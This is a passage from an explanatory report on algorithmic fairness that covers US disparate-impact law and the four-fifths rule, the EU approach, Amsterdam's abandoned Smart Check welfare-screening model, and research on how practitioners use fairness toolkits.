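The third change alone can reverse a result. If a model selects 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 under the guidelines but 0.84 when white applicants are the comparison group. The `disparate_impact` function in IBM's AI Fairness 360 uses the second method, and the user chooses which group counts as privileged.

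The fourth change takes a contested decision away from the court. In Watkins and colleagues' example of women in Brooklyn's fire service, a court would have to decide whether to compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the comparison population was too broad. The court might then have to choose between statistical tests that give conflicting results.

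Watkins and colleagues conclude that the four-fifths ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that the metric is irrelevant to such a finding. "Irrelevant" is too strong, since an expert witness would test the same selection rates used to calculate the ratio. But Watkins and colleagues are right that a toolkit cannot make a legal finding, although the name of IBM's function suggests that it can.

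Even specialists can overstate the authority of the four-fifths rule. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) warn that machine-learning researchers give the rule too much weight, but also write that the Supreme Court endorsed it in Griggs. The Court decided Griggs in March 1971, before the rule first appeared in an official document in October 1972.

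### When fixing a gap becomes disparate treatment

The other main theory under Title VII is disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Chien and colleagues analysed 15 US legal actions over algorithms, and two of them illustrate the difference. The EEOC accused iTutor of using recruiting software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60. If the software contained such a rule, an auditor could expose it without an impact ratio by changing only the date of birth. Rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged less direct discrimination, in which SafeRent's tenant-screening score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, including people with housing vouchers. Both cases were settled.

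Statistics can matter in either kind of case. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that adverse-impact analysis measures outcomes and is not a separate legal theory, and a large unexplained gap can support an inference that the employer intended it.

Some of the toolkits' methods for closing a gap create a risk of disparate treatment. Suppose an employer lowers the threshold for women from 0.60 to 0.55 to equalise selection rates. A man who scores 0.58 is rejected, while a woman with the same score is shortlisted. The 1991 act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. An employer who relied on the toolkit could therefore pass the four-fifths rule by breaking another part of the same law.

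The law is less clear when developers use race only while building the model, as pymetrics did when it discarded versions that failed the four-fifths rule. In the main precedent, Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing that it would be liable if it kept the results. But the Court also said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

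Comparing models before anyone has applied seems closer to designing a test than to throwing out its results, because no applicant loses a place they had already earned. But a developer who rejects a model for its racial selection rates is arguably still making a decision because of race. The Office of Legal Counsel similarly considers even a neutral measure intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance.

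Chien and colleagues trace such disagreements to two principles. The first is that the law forbids treating people differently by race, whatever the reason. The second is that the law exists to dismantle hierarchies between groups, which may require decision-makers to consider race. What a developer may do with a fairness metric depends on which principle the law follows, and the metric cannot settle which one it should follow.

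### Looking for a fairer model that works as well

At the third step, an applicant can win by showing that the employer turned down an equally effective alternative with less impact. This used to mean proposing a different test or qualification. With machine learning, the alternative can be another version of the same model, because many models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

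The following invented example has 500 applicants in each group, of whom 250 in group A and 200 in group B are qualified:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 250 | 240 |
| Selected from group B | 180 | 204 |
| Wrong decisions, group A | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions, group B | 80 | 74 |
| Accuracy overall | 85% | 85% |
| Impact ratio | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Each model makes 150 mistakes. If 50 of the mistakes are the same, the models disagree about 200 of the 1,000 applicants, so their selection rates could differ considerably. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model 2 and might never build it.

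A developer can search for such a model by training many versions with different features, settings or random starting points, or by penalising the gap as well as the errors during training. The developer then plots each version's accuracy against its gap and looks for one with a smaller gap and little or no loss of accuracy. The best of hundreds of versions will look good partly by luck, so the developer needs to check it on data not used in the search.

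Chien and colleagues list the search for less discriminatory models first among the gaps between fairness research and what legal investigations need. Watkins and colleagues write that regulators may ask a lender to show that its model is the least discriminatory of those that provide enough value, which usually means profit. A lender that finds a better model then has to repeat the comparison as new alternatives appear.

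The lender Upstart let outsiders try this on a model in commercial use. Upstart uses machine learning to assess applicants for personal loans, and advocates had criticised its use of information about borrowers' education. In 2020, the company agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center that Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would monitor its lending for discrimination. The firm found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants, and then looked for less discriminatory alternatives.

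The search found an alternative with a smaller gap but somewhat lower measured accuracy. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on whether the loss of accuracy was small enough that the company should be expected to accept it, and the monitorship ended in 2024 before they resolved the question.

More measurement cannot settle whether a model with a smaller gap between groups is accurate enough to replace the one a company uses. A confidence interval can show whether two models' accuracy differs by more than chance, but a lender that makes many thousands of loans can lose money from a difference too small for a test to detect. But if any measurable loss of accuracy were enough to rule out an alternative, a company could keep a large gap for the sake of a trivial gain. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, and that decision can't be derived from the accuracy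 figure or the impact ratio.

The Office of Legal Counsel would settle such disputes in the company's favour, at least under Title VII. On its reading, the applicant has to prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and loses if that is reasonably debatable. This spares the court from deciding how much the gap matters, but gives companies little reason to look for better models.

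### The federal retreat since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, directing federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact. The order is meant to end reliance on the doctrine "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order could not repeal Title VII or overturn Griggs, so applicants can still sue.

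Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC removed several AI documents from its website, including one from May 2023 that encouraged employers to check AI tools for adverse impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, such as schools and local governments. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) notes that these rules come under Title VI, a separate part of the Civil Rights Act.

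The Office of Legal Counsel's memorandum of 9 June 2026 goes further. It concludes that the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the 1978 guidelines, are unconstitutional because they impose liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions by race. To avoid this, it proposes three limits:

- The employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
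- The applicant has to show that the specific practice caused the gap, from the first complaint onwards.
- The applicant has to identify an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first limit would change the most for screening software. Under the guidelines, an employer whose procedure has adverse impact is expected to produce a validation study. If the study compares scores with job performance, it needs 34 "essential" items of documentation, by the memorandum's count. The memorandum's own standard would require only a plausible connection to the job, which an employer could claim for almost any commercial hiring model.

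The memorandum is hard to reconcile with Griggs, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that lower courts had cleared of discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk that Duke Power intended to discriminate, because it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The Office's better argument comes from Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the Court restricted liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court may eventually read Title VII the same way, but it has not yet done so.

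In the meantime, the memorandum binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, likewise tells employers that they can still be liable. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the memorandum a risk to employers, presumably because a company that relied on it could still lose in court.

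The EEOC's regulatory agenda, as described by National Law Review, projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, effective January 2027. Rescission would not bind the other agencies that issued the guidelines, but the federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to them from its own hiring rules. That change took effect on 31 July 2026 and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

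The government may also collect less data. In July, EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race, sex and job type. These reports cover employees and not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they help investigators decide which employers to examine.

### Workday and the states

The most closely watched US case about hiring software depends mainly on a different statute. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Four more applicants over 40 joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

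That order, from May 2025, lets the plaintiffs notify other older applicants, who can then join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin said the central question is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought the same evidence could settle this for everyone, however much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint case.

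Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, a view two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have taken, as HR Dive reports. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. In early July she refused to allow an immediate appeal because it would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantages older people. The Justice Department's memorandum does not affect the age claim because it expressly excludes age discrimination.

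The plaintiffs can also sue under state law. In June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). California's regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A toolkit's report could therefore help an employer in court, though it cannot settle the case.

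Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on applicants or employees, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute. New York City, by contrast, requires an audit but no particular result. Colorado's legislature passed a broader act in 2024, with a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but postponed it before it took effect and later drafted a narrower replacement.

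### European courts and the AI Act

EU law has a similar doctrine, called indirect discrimination, but its courts have left even more to judgment. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that developers cannot translate the case law into a fixed test. Judges decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, what evidence to accept and how large the gap must be. The European Court of Justice has never set a general threshold like four-fifths. Judges then ask whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means, which depends on the aim and the alternatives. Wachter and colleagues still propose that developers routinely report whether, among otherwise comparable people, a group makes up a larger share of those rejected than of those accepted, and leave it to the courts to decide whether the difference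 is unlawful.

The EU's AI Act gives developers duties that apply before a case reaches court. It classes most AI for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and developers' duties for such systems include examining training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The act sets no minimum impact ratio, so a developer who has met its requirements could still lose a discrimination case.

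## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for staff to investigate. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tested it again, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. It then tried the model on live applications and shut it down after disappointing results. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained the code, and the city ran tests for them on records it could not legally share.

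Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people from going into debt by receiving benefits they would have to pay back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

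### What the model learned from

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and could pass it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story carried by the Pulitzer Center. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

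The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the developers left out postcodes because they can be proxies for protected attributes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department.

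The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen those cases, so the data did not represent applicants in general. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of the cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. It meant that staff thought an application deserved a closer look, which is much vaguer than a finding of fraud. If staff had been quicker to apply it to people without Dutch nationality, the model would have learned the same bias, and a bias test that relied on similar judgments could have missed it.

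### The first model

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (selection rate) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
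| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last row, the false discovery rate, suggests the opposite, because a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. This rate is one minus precision, so the metrics disagree in the same way as in the COMPAS dispute.

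The base rates, calculated from the table, were about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share that was not worth investigating, which is 40% and 53% respectively.

The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

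### Which mistakes to share equally

The city decided to equalise the false positive share:

false positive share = FP / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Amsterdam reasoned that an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, so every group should bear an equal share of that burden. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that metric put too much weight on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable groups.

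*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, points out that the metric also has a practical advantage. An auditor needs only the size of a group and the number of its members whom the model wrongly flagged. The false positive rate also requires the number of true negatives, which the city can count only if someone checks applications that the model did not flag.

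The choice measures harm to each group as a whole, so it does not protect individuals who have done nothing wrong equally across nationalities. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, with the base rates above. Among applicants not worth investigating, 35% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch would still face an investigation, because such applicants make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. Someone most concerned about that risk would equalise the false positive rate instead, while someone who wanted a flag to be equally reliable for both groups would equalise the false discovery rate.

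### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the gap by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. The standard formula, from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives each combination of group and label its own weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of cases the combination would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. The following invented example has 1,000 past cases, 600 Western and 400 non-Western, half of them labelled investigation-worthy:

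| | Actual cases | Cases if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

Weighting changes the share of investigation-worthy cases from 40% to 50% in the Western group and from 65% to 50% in the non-Western group, so the model is less likely to learn to penalise features that merely indicate a non-Western nationality. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as those in the example. The city needed people's nationality to train the model this way, but not to score new applications, which is an advantage over setting a separate threshold for each group.

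The formula balances the labels in the training data but does not guarantee equal false positive shares in the model's output, so the city had to test the new model. In the test, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were now almost the same, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and after the reweighting they fared even worse by comparison. The city had not noticed, because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained.

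### Was the trade-off unavoidable?

Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of result "mathematically guaranteed", arguing that if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates always increases the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. The incompatibility theorems do not prove that this always happens.

These three metrics cannot all be equal across groups with different base rates unless the model makes no false positives. A developer may still be able to narrow the gap in one metric without widening the gap in another.

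The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had picked a quarter of the flagged non-Dutch applicants at random and removed their flags:

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | After removing a quarter of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 5.2 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.1 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

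Two gaps shrink a lot, and the third does not change because random removal takes away correct and incorrect flags in the same proportion. This policy disproves the claim, though nobody should adopt it, because it depends on nationality and ignores real errors. A model that got better at recognising errors in Dutch applications and made fewer mistakes about non-Dutch ones could narrow all three gaps.

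The metric the city chose is also easier to equalize across groups alongside other metrics than the false positive rate is. If the model flagged 40% of each group and a third of the flags in each were wrong, the groups would have equal false positive shares, selection rates and false discovery rates, even with base rates of 60% and 47%. Their false positive and true positive rates would still differ. The wider gap in false discovery rates therefore came from how this particular model changed, and no theorem required the model to become worse for parents.

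### The live pilot

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's own accounts put its start in April. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to Çapkurt's 2025 article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. The application form included a notice about the model and a way to opt out, which nobody used. Staff reviewed each flagged application with a six-question checklist before deciding whether to refer it for a full investigation.

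The gaps reopened in the pilot, but in the opposite direction from the first model's. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The pilot used the reweighted model, which had shown almost no gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in testing.

The journalists also found that the model had failed at its main task, since investigations increased and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive.

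The disagreement may be partly due to the lack of a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Comparing the pilot with earlier months would mix the model's effect with any change in who applied.

### Why the test results did not carry over

Chance could explain the gap between men and women. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A z-test on those numbers gives a p-value of 0.13, so a model that treated the sexes alike could easily produce such a gap. With groups of this size, the gap would be statistically significant only if roughly four-fifths of the flags were wrong.

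The threshold better explains the rise in investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks it was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the model's training data than in real life. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags. It might also have changed the gaps between groups, but there is no particular reason to expect that it would have removed them.

The applicants may also have changed. The test data came from 2021 and early 2022, during the pandemic, and the pilot took place more than a year later. But a general fall in the share of applications worth investigating would not explain the new gap by nationality. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flags 14% of each group. If both base rates fell to 30% and the false positive rates stayed the same, it would wrongly flag 24% of non-Dutch applicants and 18% of Dutch ones, the opposite of what happened in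 the pilot. The change would have had to affect the two groups differently to produce the pilot's result.

The reviewers' judgments are another possible cause. Staff decided which flags counted as false positives, so the metric could change with their standards even if the scores did not. Their decisions affected applicants in the pilot but not during testing. The pilot wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers, though this may be a coincidence.

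The city never established which explanation was right. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Because the sample was small, the results seem inconclusive about whether the model had become biased against women. This uncertainty also makes the good test results from before the pilot weaker evidence of fairness than they had seemed.

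### The decision to stop

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt is vice-chair of the Amsterdam personal data commission, one of the bodies the city had consulted, and objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the unwanted kinds.

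Under the city's handbook, developers were supposed to agree on a threshold for each fairness metric with the people concerned before running the bias analysis. With a threshold such as "no group's false positive share may exceed another's by more than 20%", the city could have calculated in advance how many applications the pilot needed. Neither the model nor caseworkers could have met a requirement of certainty, however long the pilot lasted.

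### What the critics objected to

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had called for an end to the project in March 2022, before the city had tested the first model. The city first presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and two more meetings failed to win it over. The council made three main objections:

- Some of the proposed features, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
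- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and some other features. The other two objections would apply equally to a model with no gaps, so no fairness metric could answer them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said all its members had opposed the model. Henk Kroon, who helps people on benefits at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind the technology and that their mistakes would become harder to correct.

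Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, criticised both the bias correction and the project itself. He warned that after reweighting by nationality, the model might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that this would be hard to detect. The reweighting formula supports his warning, since it balances the labels for each nationality group as a whole but not for the men and women within it.

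De Zwart's main objection was that the city should not judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He said the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023, he formally advised the city to stop, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

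De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check because, in his view, its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He was probably right that better test results would not have persuaded them. But they had given reasons for their opposition, and the city could have debated those before spending an estimated €500,000 on development, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

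The elected city council had little chance to hold that debate. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and that the city was informing them without asking for their approval. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

### Back to the caseworkers

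After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam returned to the screening process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", because many of de Zwart's concerns apply to caseworkers too. The ethical-AI consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct.

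This is a good reply to anyone who opposed Smart Check only because it was biased, but a weaker one to the Participation Council, which had never defended the caseworkers. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always called it discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to concentrate on the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of people on benefits.

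Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI again to assess welfare applicants. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists Smart Check as out of use. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

In the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether, since everyone has some. He announced a small trial that would add random checks to the ones staff make when something looks suspicious. Random checks could supply a sample of cases that no caseworker had chosen, which Smart Check's training data lacked. The city could compare the two kinds of check to estimate how often each group's cases contain errors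 and whether staff suspect some groups too readily.

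## How organisations use the toolkits

Amsterdam's developers compared several metrics, gave reasons for their choice and paid for outside advice. Studies of practitioners elsewhere describe people with less time and guidance, who also need other people's agreement before they can act on a gap they have measured.

### Eleven developers and a tutoring model

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use toolkits on a realistic task. All had come across fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before. The practitioners first used records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools to build a model that predicted who needed extra tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to apply it to their model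 while thinking aloud.

Nine participants assumed that sex was a protected attribute worth checking. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes, and none of the seven considered that other features might be proxies. A developer who deletes the sex column can also no longer compare girls' results with boys', which is the toolkit's main job.

Some participants also changed the problem they were solving to suit the toolkits. Seven began with models that predict a number, and five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. The switch can affect pupils. If a model predicts grades, a teacher with 20 tutoring places can offer them to the 20 pupils with the lowest predictions. If it only outputs yes or no, the teacher depends on a cutoff that the developer chose, perhaps to match a tutorial. Only two participants raised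 concerns about fitting the problem to the tool.

Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' tutorials and documentation. Only one tried to reason through what a choice of metric or protected attribute might imply. Participants may have rushed because they had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar toolkits. But they said they would look for a ready-made example at work too, and in an accompanying survey 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

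A year earlier, Lee and Singh had used focus groups, interviews and a survey to compare six open-source toolkits with what practitioners said they needed. They found that a toolkit has to fit into the software people already use. Of the 11 participants in Deng and colleagues' study, 10 agreed, and eight mentioned that Fairlearn resembles scikit-learn, a machine-learning library they already knew.

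*Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) found that toolkits strongly influenced the critical decisions that 20 practitioners made with them in a simulated scenario. A metric copied from a tutorial could therefore shape a real decision even if nobody had considered whether the metric suited the case.

### Do toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Critics fear that developers will run a toolkit, get a passing number and stop thinking. To look for this, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners around spring 2022 for *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023). Eleven had experience with Fairlearn and nine with AI Fairness 360. The other ten did one modelling task, received a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then did a second task, so the researchers could compare their approach before and after.

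The toolkits made people more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. They did not affect how much people thought about issues that no metric covers, such as whether to build the system at all or how its data workers are treated. Some practitioners applied the metrics without reflecting on their limits, which is the "checkbox culture" of the paper's title. Training, personal background and especially organisational incentives also shaped how people used the toolkits.

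Balayn and colleagues did not find that practitioners considered other harms less after the tutorial, so their results support a milder criticism than the critics' fear that toolkits make developers forget about those harms. However, only ten people did both tasks, and practice on the first may have affected how they did on the second. The participants were also unpaid volunteers who typically wanted to learn about algorithmic harms, and some were recruited through the toolkits' own chat channels. Box-ticking may be more common among developers who are less interested in the subject.

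*Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners* (Pandey, 2022), a bachelor's thesis supervised by three of the same researchers, gives more detail on which metrics experienced users choose. The two studies probably share many interviews, so they are not independent evidence. Of ten Fairlearn users, six said they would use its metrics, and between them they picked only 5 of the 17 available, mostly selection rates and error rates. One of the others said a doctor might know best which metric suited a medical case. Pandey concluded that a toolkit helps people find harms they already knew to look for.

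### What public code shows

These interviews cover the toolkits and users of 2022. More recent evidence comes mainly from public code and a survey. Of the 204 public projects that Das and colleagues found using a fairness library in March 2025, about 71% were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and demonstrations. The remaining 60 dealt with practical problems, including credit approval and keeping patients in care.

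In 50 of those 60 projects, developers detected bias with basic measures such as counts of false positives. Ten directly called functions for group metrics such as demographic parity, and none used metrics for subgroups or individuals. Developers of the 50 projects may still have examined group differences, because they could count false positives separately for men and women and compare the results by hand. Developers can also call a fairness library without testing for fairness. One project used a function from Fairness Indicators that only converts a file of comments into another format.

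Public code also leaves out most of what companies do. The number of practical projects has grown, but so has machine learning, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that fairness projects may not have become a larger share of it.

Das and colleagues also sorted 4,212 messages from the libraries' public issue pages by topic. About a third concerned datasets, a fifth asked for or gave opinions, often on what to look for or which metric to use, and 12% dealt with preparing a model's features. The researchers conclude that developers face many troubleshooting problems, but they assigned only 1% of messages to that topic, counting installation separately. Their figures better support their other conclusion, that people are unsure how to apply the libraries. That conclusion also needs some caution, because many messages come from people who build the libraries and are debating what to add.

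Some of the libraries are no longer maintained. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) collected 62 projects and checked whether anyone had changed the code within the past year. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025), a related literature survey, reports that only 20 met this test. The test is crude, because a single trivial change is enough for a project to count as active, and a finished tool may not need any changes. Only 10 of the 62 projects supported language models or other text-processing models, so a company that screens applicants with a language model has fewer tools to choose from.

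### Why people adopt a toolkit

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 software practitioners in 15 countries about what leads them to use fairness toolkits. Respondents rated statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers estimated how strongly each factor was linked to the intention to use a toolkit, holding the other factors constant. A link of 0.47 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the factor goes with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in intention. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard deviations of the estimates.

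| Factor | Link with intention to use a toolkit | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the toolkit will help with the job | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Habit | 0.32 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| Support and resources from the organisation | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| Belief that important others think they should use it | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.14 |

Habit was also the strongest predictor of how often people used a toolkit. Neither organisational support nor other people's views had a statistically significant link with intention to use one, which seems to contradict Balayn and colleagues' emphasis on incentives.

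The contradiction is weaker than it looks. The estimated link between organisational support and actual toolkit use was 0.09, with a range from about −0.01 to 0.20. The link between intending to use a toolkit and using it was only 0.16, which falls within that range, so support could matter as much as intention. If an employer requires a fairness check before every release, its staff will also form the habit, and in a survey taken at one moment the employer's influence may show up as the effect of habit. The survey also covers only whether people use a toolkit, and the organisation has much more control over whether anyone acts on the result.

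### After someone has measured a gap

In the earlier invented example, an employer's model rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men. An analyst has found the gap with a toolkit and wants the company to close it.

Someone with authority first has to agree that the gap matters. In Deng and colleagues' survey, only 5 of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 were unsure. Eleven said their organisation would give them enough time and resources to address a concern, and 10 said it would not. Of the 24 who answered a question about what influences their decision to test for fairness, 22 said demand from stakeholders was important. One wrote that the decision depended on whether superiors raised concerns. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but the answers suggest that analysts will find it harder to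 get a gap addressed if their managers have not asked about fairness.

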